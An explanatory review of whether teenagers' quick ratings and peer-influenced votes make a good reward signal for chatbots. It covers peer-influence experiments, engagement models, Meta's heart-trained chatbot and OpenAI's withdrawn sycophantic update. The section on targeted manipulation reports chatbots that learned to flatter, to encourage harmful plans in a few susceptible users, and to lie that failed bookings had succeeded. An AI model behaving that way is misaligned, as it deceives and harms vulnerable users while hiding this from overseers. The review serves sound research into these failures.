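Powers and colleagues tested whether features of the decision, the peers or the experiment explained this variation. Observation by peers had a significant effect only when the peers also expressed a preference for risk. Otherwise, the effect was extremely small. The team did not consistently find signs of publication bias, but they questioned whether the field's usual experiments reflect real life.

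### What peers do and what they say

A later meta-analysis found an average effect almost three times as large (g = 0.47). Zachary Meehan's doctoral dissertation at the University of Delaware, *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), combined 79 experimental reports with more than 9,500 participants.

Powers and colleagues analysed observation and risk taking, while Meehan's analysis included peer presence, peer norms and peer feedback, and counted helpful and antisocial behaviour as well as risks. If a student picks the finished essay while three friends sit nearby, that is presence. If the student has seen all three friends pick it first, that is a norm, and if they say "good choice" afterwards, that is feedback.

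Norms had the strongest effect. Adolescents were more likely to do something after seeing peers do it than when peers were only present or gave feedback (coefficient 0.36). If this coefficient is the difference in g, and if half the experiments tested norms, the average g would be 0.65 for norms and 0.29 for everything else. That share is a guess, but the example shows that including norms could raise the overall average considerably.

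How researchers score the results probably matters too. Suppose half the adolescents have daring friends and take more risks, while the other half have cautious friends and take fewer, by the same amount. The average effect on risk taking is zero, even though everyone's choices have become more like their friends'. An analysis of conformity would count both changes as influence.

Peers can lead adolescents to take more risks or fewer. *Social learning across adolescence*, a review, describes a driving experiment in which adolescents drove more riskily than they did alone when their passenger accepted risk, and less riskily when their passenger avoided it.

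In *Peer feedback decreases impulsive choice in adolescents with and without attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, peer feedback that favoured waiting made adolescents more willing to wait for a larger reward, but feedback that favoured taking the money sooner did not make them less willing. The researchers point out that the feedback favouring waiting was closer to what participants already preferred. Friends who praise a finished essay might therefore have little effect on a student who firmly wants an explanation.

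Norms can still influence a choice made in private. In *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*, Slagter, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2026) tested 457 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 18. The pupils decided how many cards to turn over from a set in which most cards won points and a few lost 250 points. When they played again two or three weeks later, they saw the real choice of a friend or a popular classmate before making their own. About half knew that peers would see their final choices, and the rest chose in private.

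Peers' choices influenced pupils equally whether the choices were public or private, although the researchers had expected popular classmates to have more influence in public. Friends had slightly more influence than popular classmates. Pupils presumably had reasons besides looking good for following their peers. They may have treated a friend's choice as useful information, or wanted to be like their friends even when nobody would know.

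### Audiences that don't increase risk taking

An audience sometimes has no effect on risk taking, or reduces it. In *Explore with Me*, Lorenz and Kray (2022) asked 184 people aged 8 to 18 to inflate virtual balloons. Each pump added five cents, but participants lost the money in any balloon that burst. They inflated 30 balloons alone and 30 while they wrongly believed that someone of their own age and sex was watching by webcam.

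The imaginary observer did not change the average number of pumps. Lorenz and Kray also fitted a model that separates several tendencies behind each decision. In this model, being observed reduced the tendency to keep pumping regardless of the likely result. The evidence for this is modest (p = 0.030) and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four such tendencies. Participants averaged about 26 pumps when 64 would have earned the most, so taking more risk would have increased their earnings.

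Being observed also increased exploration, mainly among the younger girls, and this difference shrank towards mid-adolescence. The model measures exploration with β, so a low value may reflect either curiosity or carelessness, as in the learning games. An audience might therefore make some young users' ratings noisier, but the evidence is weakest for 13- to 17-year-olds, who are old enough to use most chatbots.

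Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present*, had 327 Dutch adolescents aged 12 to 16 play a version of the traffic-light game. Those who played with two same-sex classmates ran 33.9% of yellow lights, compared with 33.5% for those who played alone. The "alone" group wore headphones but shared a classroom, which could have hidden an effect. The team later tested a smaller group in an empty room and again found no increase in risk taking with peers.

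Boys tended to take more risks when classmates were present and girls tended to take fewer, a difference hidden in the overall figures. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither change was significant on its own. Only 79 adolescents completed the game with peers, so this is weak evidence for treating boys' ratings differently from girls'. Peers had no greater effect on 12- and 13-year-olds than on older participants, although Defoe and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have been too close in age to reveal a difference.

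Real friends do not always make a difference either. In *Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences Across Adolescence*, Chen, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) tested 128 people aged about 12 to 22 in pairs of friends. Participants chose between a certain $5 and various gambles during a video call, sometimes with the friend watching on a shared screen. Being watched had no additional age-dependent effect on risky choices.

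### Adults copy their peers too

The two driving games found no effect of peers on adults aged 24 and over, but peers can influence adults in other situations. Lorenz and Kray describe an experiment from *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (2014) in which a peer's encouragement made both adolescents and adults take more risks in a gambling task. Being observed without encouragement affected only the adolescents.

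*Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* reports an experiment in which 563 people, from late childhood to adulthood, rated how risky everyday situations were. The researchers then showed them how a group of teenagers or adults had rated each situation, and asked them to rate it again. People of all ages shifted their ratings towards the ones they had been shown, but older people shifted less.

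A developer who discounts teenagers' ratings because of peer influence would therefore need to show that adults in the same setting are less affected. If adults also see the vote count, their ratings have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree, and discarding the teenagers' ratings would not fix it.

### Four ways to rate the same answer

None of these experiments involved ratings of AI output, so applying their findings to chatbots is inference. Even the link between risk taking in a driving game and in real traffic is weak. Among Defoe and colleagues' participants, the game measure had a correlation of 0.14 with self-reported risky behaviour in traffic, such as cycling through a red light.

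A private thumbs-up most resembles the conditions in which people played alone. Adolescents and adults took similar risks in those conditions in both driving games, so the research on peer presence gives little reason to discount a private rating. But a private rating can still reflect norms, as card choices did in the study by Slagter and colleagues. If all of a student's friends get chatbots to write their essays, the student may come to prefer finished essays even when alone. This may not be a distortion, because people of any age pick up many of their preferences from friends.

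When friends can see a reaction, a student may use it to communicate with them, much like a like on Instagram. The effect probably depends on what the friends favour. To get a sense of scale, suppose again that a student values an explanation one point more than a finished essay and has a β of 1. Statisticians often convert g into a shift in log-odds by multiplying it by about 1.8, and with β at 1 this is the same as a shift in points. If friends who favour the essay affected ratings as strongly as peers affect behaviour in the experiments, the results would be:

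| Effect of the friends | Hedges' g | Student picks the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% |
| Average effect of observation | 0.16 | 67% |
| Average effect of all kinds of peer influence | 0.47 | 54% |
| Top of the estimated range for observation | 0.71 | 43% |

Only the largest of these effects would reverse the student's usual choice. In a study group where everyone wanted to learn the material, the friends might instead push the student towards the explanation.

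When people share an account, the developer may not know who gave each rating. Suppose two friends have opposite tastes, each picks their own favourite 88% of the time, and they rate equally often. Each answer would then get half of the account's votes, as it would from a single rater with a β of zero. The ratings would look random to the developer, even though both friends are fairly consistent.

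People who share an account may also rate on each other's behalf. In some of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a participant's choice also determined what the friend received. Younger adolescents gave more weight to the friend's outcome and were more willing to give up their own money. A 13-year-old might approve an answer because it suits a friend who uses the same login.

The effect of another person's presence on adolescents' choices probably depends on whether that person is a friend or a parent. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, a review, reports that the effect of peers on risk taking disappeared in experiments that added a slightly older adult to the group. The effect was also absent when the participant's mother or an unfamiliar adult was present. Ratings given on a family tablet may therefore differ from those that classmates give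 together, even if both accounts belong to 15-year-olds.

Ratings that people make after seeing others' votes are the most worrying. The visible votes provide a norm, which had the strongest effect in Meehan's analysis, and the setting closely resembles the experiment in which people revised their ratings of everyday risks. The votes also depend on one another, so a hundred of them contain less information than a hundred independent judgments.

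In an invented example, students vote one after another between the explanation and the essay, and each can see which is ahead. All of them value the explanation one point more, with a β of 1, but whichever answer is leading gains 1.5 points of appeal. The first student has a 27% chance of picking the essay. If that happens, the next student has a 62% chance of picking it too, even though both would prefer the explanation on their own.

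If voting continues indefinitely, the essay ends up permanently ahead in about 14% of such groups. With independent votes, the explanation would eventually take a permanent lead in every group. More votes do not correct the wrong results, because each new student sees the misleading total. A developer could prevent this by hiding the total until the student has voted. Keeping each student's vote secret would probably not be enough, since Slagter and colleagues' pupils followed their peers just as closely when nobody would see what they chose.

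## Likes, engagement and quick ratings in deployed products

On Instagram, teenagers respond slightly more strongly than adults to likes. Companies have already run into trouble by training chatbots on quick reactions from users of all ages, and teenagers could make that problem worse.

### What likes do to the people who receive them

In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) compared how adolescents and adults react to likes. They analysed 1.7 million posts by 16,613 Instagram users. About 7,700 were adolescents with estimated ages of 13 to 19, and the rest were adults with estimated ages of 30 to 39. The data included the time of each post and the number of likes it received.

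Their model treats posting a little like foraging. Posting more often brings more likes but takes more effort, so each person settles on a typical wait between posts. After each post, the model compares the likes received with the person's previous average, allowing for effort, and adjusts the wait by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', so the same difference between actual and expected likes would change an average adolescent's wait by 44% more, other things being equal. The estimated effort of posting was about the same in both groups.

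In this study, being "more sensitive to social feedback" means that likes have more influence on when someone posts next. An adolescent who stops getting likes should therefore also lose interest sooner than an adult would. The phrase does not mean that adolescents enjoy likes more than adults do or have worse judgment.

The difference is also tiny compared with the variation within each group, at 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed bell curves, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher one than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. Measurement error may hide a larger difference. In simulations with known learning rates, the model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true values. The model still detected a difference between simulated groups, but it would be poor at identifying which individual teenagers care most about likes.

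Age may not explain the whole gap. The adolescents received about 208 likes per post and the adults about 97. Da Silva Pinho's team suggest that adults may care less about likes because their followers are a smaller and less representative sample of the people they know. The posts also date from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram let users hide their likes.

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues controlled for differences in audience in an experiment with 92 adolescents aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults aged 30 to 40. Participants scrolled through a feed of memes and posted some of their own. Their posts received 28 to 34 likes each for the first seven minutes, then 6 to 18 for the next seven. After the drop in likes, mood fell by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale among adolescents and by 2.7 among adults. But neither group changed how quickly it posted, which is the behaviour that the Instagram model describes.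 Everyone also received more likes in the first half, so the larger fall in adolescents' mood could partly reflect their getting bored with the memes sooner.

The third study used brain scans of 96 people aged 18 to 24, who had been posting on Instagram for nearly six years on average. The volumes of several regions, including the amygdala, helped predict how strongly a person's posting had responded to likes. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. The study had no older comparison group, and it can't show whether the brain differences came before or after the years of Instagram use.

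All three studies concern feedback that teenagers receive, whereas a reward model learns from feedback that they give. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a like is praise. If praise such as "great question!" works the same way, it would affect teenagers' return visits slightly more than adults', and a developer who trained on return visits would end up with a chatbot that praises people more. The effect could easily be weaker than on Instagram, though, because a like comes from another person and a chatbot can praise everybody.

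### Using something more than one wants to

People can keep using a product without being glad that they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that relies on engagement to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it. Some guests may love crisps, but others may wish someone would take the bowl away.

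Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The user consumes items one at a time, such as videos or, in a chatbot, replies. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking self, and the best alternative use of the time is worth W. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. But with probability p the item also hooks the impulsive self, and then the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". For someone who decides to visit, the averages are:

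session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the forward-looking self wanted. The second part covers the items the user consumed after wanting to stop, which take up time and bring no benefit. The forward-looking self anticipates both and stays away if the net value of a visit would be negative.

Suppose a student is talking to a chatbot, each reply is worth 2 points, and the alternative use of the time is worth 1. These numbers are invented, but the formulas then give the following results for different versions of the chatbot:

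| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Replies per visit | Net value to the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop using | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop using | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0, because the student stays away | 0 |

A developer who tested the second and third versions would see visits grow from five replies to nine in both cases, and couldn't tell from session length alone that the student gains from one change and loses from the other. If the developer kept increasing p, visits would be longest, at ten replies, when p reached about 0.83. At that point the net value is exactly zero, and any further increase makes the student quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version that maximises engagement is always the worst one that people will still use.

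Usually more than one thing changes at once. In another of their examples, replies become more valuable as they leave users wanting more, and engagement and net value at first rise together, then diverge. A long session is therefore not evidence that a product is bad for people, either.

The model assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. A student who didn't realise that p was 0.9 would keep coming back for 14 replies at a net loss of 4 points, and the developer would never see the sudden departure that serves as a warning. The model also treats the forward-looking self's wishes as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said observers cannot avoid. A student who talks to a chatbot until midnight and regrets it the next morning may have judged better the night before.

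If the dual-systems model is right, the same chatbot may have a higher p for a teenager than for an adult. If p is 0.8 for the teenager and 0.5 for the adult, and everything else is as in the original version, the teenager reads nine replies and gains 1 point, while the adult reads six and gains 4. A developer who counts replies would give more weight to the teenager, who benefits less.

### Whether teenagers want to cut down

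Surveys provide a rough check on this, because people who use something more than they want to should often say so. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,391 American teenagers from autumn 2024, 45% said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back (CNN, 2025).

Fewer teenagers say they spend too much time on particular apps than on social media overall. Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, report that 28% of teenage TikTok users thought they spent too much time on it, compared with 19% each for Instagram and Snapchat. Most said their time on each was about right. Some teenagers may use several apps, none of them excessively, and still feel that the total is too much.

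Adults seem to be at least as dissatisfied, although the only closely matching question is about smartphones. CNN's *More than a third of teens say they spend too much time* reports that 38% of teenagers in an earlier Pew survey said they spent too much time on their smartphones. Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, found that 53% of adults said the same, including 70% of those under 30 and 25% of those aged 65 and over. The surveys took place in different years, and teenagers' answers can change quickly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But these figures don't support the idea that regret about screen time is highest in the mid-teens.

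Adults also have trouble cutting back when they want to. Of those who had tried to use their smartphones less in the previous year, only a quarter told Bishop and colleagues that they had been very or extremely successful, and this share varied little with age. A 40-year-old's usage data can therefore include a good deal of use that they would rather have avoided.

Teenagers may fail to notice a problem that other people can see. When Pew asked parents about their own teenager's use of TikTok, 44% said it was too much. These parents may have noticed lost sleep, or they may just dislike TikTok. Some teenagers also seem to knowingly accept a harm. Faverio and colleagues report that 37% of teenage users said TikTok hurt their sleep, so at least 9% thought so without saying that they used it too much.

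None of these questions was about chatbots, but the surveys show that a minority of teenagers does much of the chatbot use. According to Pew Research Center (2025), 25% of teenage users talk to chatbots several times a day or almost constantly, while 28% do so less often than several times a week. A developer who counts messages or visits is mostly measuring the heavy users, who are also the most likely to have trouble stopping.

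### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Pressing a heart is at least deliberate, and Han and colleagues at Meta tested training a chatbot to earn more of them. They also used two reward models trained on expert annotations, and in every version they gave the one for helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and the one for safety a weight of 0.3. They gave the model that predicted hearts a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

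Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave. Meta could therefore predict before a launch whether a new version would receive more hearts, but the correlation doesn't show that hearts measure what users would want on reflection.

In the live test, the aggressive version received 28% more hearts, a gain far too large to be chance. The moderate version received 9.7% more, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because that range is calculated as if every message were independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

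Both versions got worse by the annotators' standards. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Safety scores also fell, partly because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the predictor sometimes marked down correct refusals. Removing unsafe examples from the predictor's training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety model to counteract the bias.

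The most visible change was in the chatbot's personality. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A chatbot that learned from hearts would therefore change most in the conversations where people are most emotionally involved.

The chatbot's habit of saying "bye" also shows that quick signals can conflict. Training on hearts led it to end conversations, while a reward based on the number of messages would have led it to prolong them, and neither habit has much to do with the quality of its answers.

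Meta made engagement the explicit goal for a different product, the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The team considered users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, so trained annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair. The team used two signals from ordinary users, a thumbs-up and whether the person replied within ten minutes, but only to help select training examples.

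Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, such increases could come from conversations that stay interesting for longer or from ones that are harder to stop, and the two measures don't distinguish between these causes.

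The reward model scored one version's replies higher than the previous version's on 71% of prompts from users, but on only 44% of prompts from internal testers. When Meta released that version, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect predictor, and from then on they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. This helps Meta avoid misjudging what people will use, but it does not protect people from using the product more than they want.

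### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a company regretting a chatbot that users rated well. OpenAI says the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

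A hypothetical example shows how this kind of dilution works. Suppose a user has made a mistake. The primary signal scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point higher than an answer that agrees, while the signal from thumbs ratings scores the agreeable answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction is ahead by 0.4 points. If its share falls to 60%, the agreeable answer is ahead by 0.2 points, so the chatbot learns to agree even though the ratings and the primary signal's accuracy haven't changed.

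The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of evidence. Automated tests generally looked good, and so did the small user trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to launch because users had responded well, but a trial that measures whether users like a model cannot detect flattery if they like being flattered.

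It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and does not compare versions of the update with and without the thumbs signal. Feedback is also probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence. One study found sycophancy in models that had not yet learned from human ratings, though a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. A comparison of 17 models found that training on preferences amplified sycophancy.

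OpenAI also says it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Some were presumably teenagers, since one in eight American teenagers has asked a chatbot for emotional support or advice. But OpenAI does not break down the ratings by age, so nobody outside the company can tell whether teenagers favoured the flattering model more than adults did.

### Learning whom to manipulate

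*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots learned to treat a few susceptible users badly and everyone else well, which is harder to notice than flattering everyone.

The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed and the user didn't see the error. The chatbots almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist was encouraging violence and drug use, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

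Not everyone would reward a therapist for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of honest advice. A chatbot that can't tell the two groups apart does best by being honest with everyone, which gets 98% approval. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets 100% by encouraging the susceptible users and being honest with the rest. Training rewards even this gain of two percentage points, and the majority's ratings do nothing to prevent it, because those users still get honest advice.

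In the invented example about essays, the reward model gave each answer a single score for everybody, so adolescents had to supply about 76% of the labels before the finished essay ranked above the explanation. But reward models usually score an answer in the context of the conversation. If homework questions, spelling or stored memories suggest that a user is probably 15, the model can learn one ranking for teenagers and another for adults. The adults' ratings would then no longer outweigh a bias that most teenagers share, even if teenagers supplied only a small fraction of the data.

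Ordinary safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as before training. Adding examples of safe behaviour helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired with the booking assistant, which stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

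These results show that such targeting is possible but don't establish that it is common. Language models played all the users, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. The descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers left out these hints, but real people's weaknesses may be harder to detect from a few messages.

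Some evidence from real people is consistent with this. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the annotators who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. A chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A student who has talked to a chatbot for an hour has given it far more information that it could exploit.

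### Whether teenagers' reactions are worse

The Meta and OpenAI cases involved users in general, and Williams and colleagues used simulated users. These cases show that quick feedback is a weak guide to what people want at any age, but they provide no evidence that teenagers' feedback is worse. If adults also give hearts to farewells, excluding everyone under 18 would not have stopped a chatbot from learning to say "bye" for hearts.

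*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) offers a more direct comparison than the card and driving games, because it had adolescents judge AI output. It tested 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot was warm and personal, and told the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. The other was supportive but more formal, and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

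Among those who gave a definite answer, 67% of the adolescents preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the formal one and 19% liked both equally. Of the parents, 53% preferred the warm chatbot and 29% the formal one. A reward model trained on these preferences, with ties left out and β set to 1, would score the warm style 1.58 points above the formal style using the adolescents' labels and 0.62 points above it using the parents'. If a fifth of the labels came from adolescents and the rest from parents, the difference would be 0.78 points. At that share, the adolescents' labels would only slightly strengthen a preference the parents already had.

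The comparison has some weaknesses. The paper is inconsistent about whether parents chose for their child or for themselves, and a parent might well want a more formal chatbot for a 12-year-old than for their own use. Participants read conversations rather than having their own. The formal chatbot was also rather stilted and referred to itself as "it", so some adolescents may have preferred the other chatbot because it was better written.

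Asking adolescents whether an answer was helpful, instead of whether they liked it, may not stop a warm tone from influencing their ratings. Kim and colleagues say that adolescents found the warm and formal chatbots similarly helpful, but on a five-point scale, the warm one scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the formal one 3.88. That gap is larger than the statistically significant gap in trust, so the experiment is only weak evidence that adolescents can separate how helpful an answer is from how friendly it sounds.

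The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot were also about 0.6 standard deviations more anxious than those who preferred the formal one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. These are correlations, and a lonely student may have good reason to want a kind reply. But if anxious teenagers reward a particular style and their messages reveal their anxiety, a chatbot could learn to use that style mainly with them. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that this could happen even if the group were very small.

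Teenagers' reactions are therefore most likely to worsen the problem in emotional and social conversations. Meta's hearts increased most in these conversations, and Kim's team found a difference between adolescents and adults in one of them. There is less reason to expect this in a conversation about photosynthesis, where a 15-year-old rater's main disadvantage is knowing too little biology. Even in emotional conversations, a preference for warmth does not prove bad judgment. A company that knew its users' ages could ask teenagers and adults to reconsider some of their ratings a few days later and see which group changed its mind more often.

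## Ways to weight feedback by age, person and task

A developer who keeps a record of who gave each rating can make some ratings count for more than others. The simplest way is to multiply the penalty for each comparison by a weight, w, when fitting the reward model:

total penalty = sum of w × [−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)]

A rating with a weight of 1 is counted in full, and a rating with a weight of 0 is not counted. To choose sensible weights, the developer needs to estimate roughly how much each rating reveals about what the rater wants, which for some ratings is nothing.

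### Four things a rating can be

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides ratings into four kinds, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference but has to answer anyway. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings from about 1,500 people, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. One PRISM rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

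A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as a rater skipping the text. One person scored the same answer, which only repeated the question, 47 points one time and 1 point another. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may still be unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding non-attitudes, treating constructed preferences with caution, repairing the task when it produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences. They propose four consistency tests to help tell these apart. A developer can ask for the same rating again later, reword an item without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two answers, or check whether a person takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

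The team found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave two identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine but unsettled. The classification depends heavily on their judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about, say, a greeting. Their overall rates of inconsistency are less convincing, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs they counted as inconsistent involved identical answers. In the others, the raters may have liked one answer more.

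PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. In simulated panels of five raters, filtering out the inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

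A developer's choice of filter can therefore change what a chatbot learns to treat as harmful, but this does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. In the appendix, 17 verdicts reverse when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half votes, so some reversals would probably occur with any change of voters. The ratio can also penalise good judgment, because someone who carefully distinguishes mild self-harm prompts from serious ones looks less consistent than someone who gives them all 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

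### What two age groups mean by "helpful"

All four tests compare people with themselves, so they cannot show whether two people understand the question the same way. Suppose 15-year-olds take "helpful" to mean that an answer gets the homework done, and 40-year-olds take it to mean that the answer teaches something. Each group could repeat its own ratings a week later, with different wording and in reverse order. Both would pass every test, and the developer would still be averaging ratings of two different qualities. This is a failure of measurement invariance, which Ghafouri and colleagues say consistency checks cannot detect.

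Psychologists check whether a question works the same way for two groups by testing for differential item functioning. They match people from each group who have similar overall levels of whatever the questionnaire measures, then check whether the groups still answer that question differently. A chatbot developer could apply this idea using explanations of photosynthesis that vary separately in accuracy, warmth and completeness. If an extra factual error lowered adults' helpfulness ratings by 20 points and teenagers' by 5, even though both groups spotted errors equally well, "helpful" might mean different things to them.

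Or teenagers may understand the word the same way but mind errors less. To find out, the developer could ask a concrete question instead, such as "Could a student explain photosynthesis after reading this?" If the age gap closes, the original wording caused it and the developer should change that wording. If the gap remains, the groups may want different things. The developer could also interview raters about what they thought the question meant.

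This problem may also occur among adults. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people over 60 rated online comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed the same dataset and found no overall age difference after accounting for each rater's personal baseline. But hateful words had more influence on older people's ratings. Age groups may therefore agree on average about how offensive comments are while relying on different cues.

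### The missing adolescent dataset

No public dataset appears to contain comparisons of chatbot answers by a large group of 13- to 17-year-olds for training a reward model. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents compared only two styles of answer. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) reports on 66 people aged 13 to 21 who labelled about 5,000 toxic messages. Only five participants were under 16, and marking a message as toxic is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

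Adults sometimes judge answers on adolescents' behalf. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' safety for children, parents assessed whether answers to minors were safe and suitable for an adolescent. The dataset includes 802 comparisons between answers. Parents' views of what is suitable are poor evidence of what adolescents prefer.

Research on adults shows that age matters for some judgments and not for others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked chatbots by adults' preferences. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Adults under 35 declared ties slightly less often than those aged 55 and over (9.7% of comparisons, compared with 12.5%), which could mean that the younger adults had clearer preferences or took less care. By contrast, *HumT DumT* (2025)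 found no significant age difference in PRISM raters' liking for human-like language.

### How much a noisy label is worth

Suppose again that adults and adolescents both value answer A one point more than answer B, with β = 2 for adults and β = 1 for adolescents. If A's lead is d points, a rater picks A with probability p = σ(βd). Statisticians measure how much one choice reveals about d with a quantity called Fisher information, which in this case is:

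information = β²p(1 − p)

The β² factor is there because the choices of a rater with a high β respond more sharply to a change in d. The p(1 − p) factor is small when a choice is nearly certain, because a predictable choice reveals little. An adult's choice contains 4 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.42, units of information, and an adolescent's contains 1 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20.

An adolescent's label is therefore worth a little under half as much as an adult's. With 100 adult labels, the standard error of the estimated lead is 0.15 points. Adding 100 adolescent labels reduces it to 0.13, as much as adding 47 adult labels would. A developer who discarded the adolescents' labels would lose that improvement for nothing. (The earlier figure of five adolescent labels for each adult label applied to a simple majority vote. Here the developer knows both values of β and is estimating the size of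 the lead.)

To use each group's β properly, the developer has to put it inside the penalty formula, −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)). If the developer uses β = 1 for everyone, the adults' labels imply a lead of 2 points and the adolescents' a lead of 1, so changing the weights only moves the estimate between 1 and 2. With the correct β for each group, both sets of labels imply a lead of 1.

The noisier rater is sometimes the more informative one:

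| A's lead over B | Information in an adult's choice (β = 2) | Information in an adolescent's choice (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 point | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 points | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 points | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When A leads by 2 or 3 points, adults pick it almost every time, so their choices barely distinguish a lead of 2 from a lead of 3. Adolescents make more mistakes, and the size of the lead can be inferred from how often they make them. Adolescents' choices are more informative than adults' once the lead exceeds about 1.7 points.

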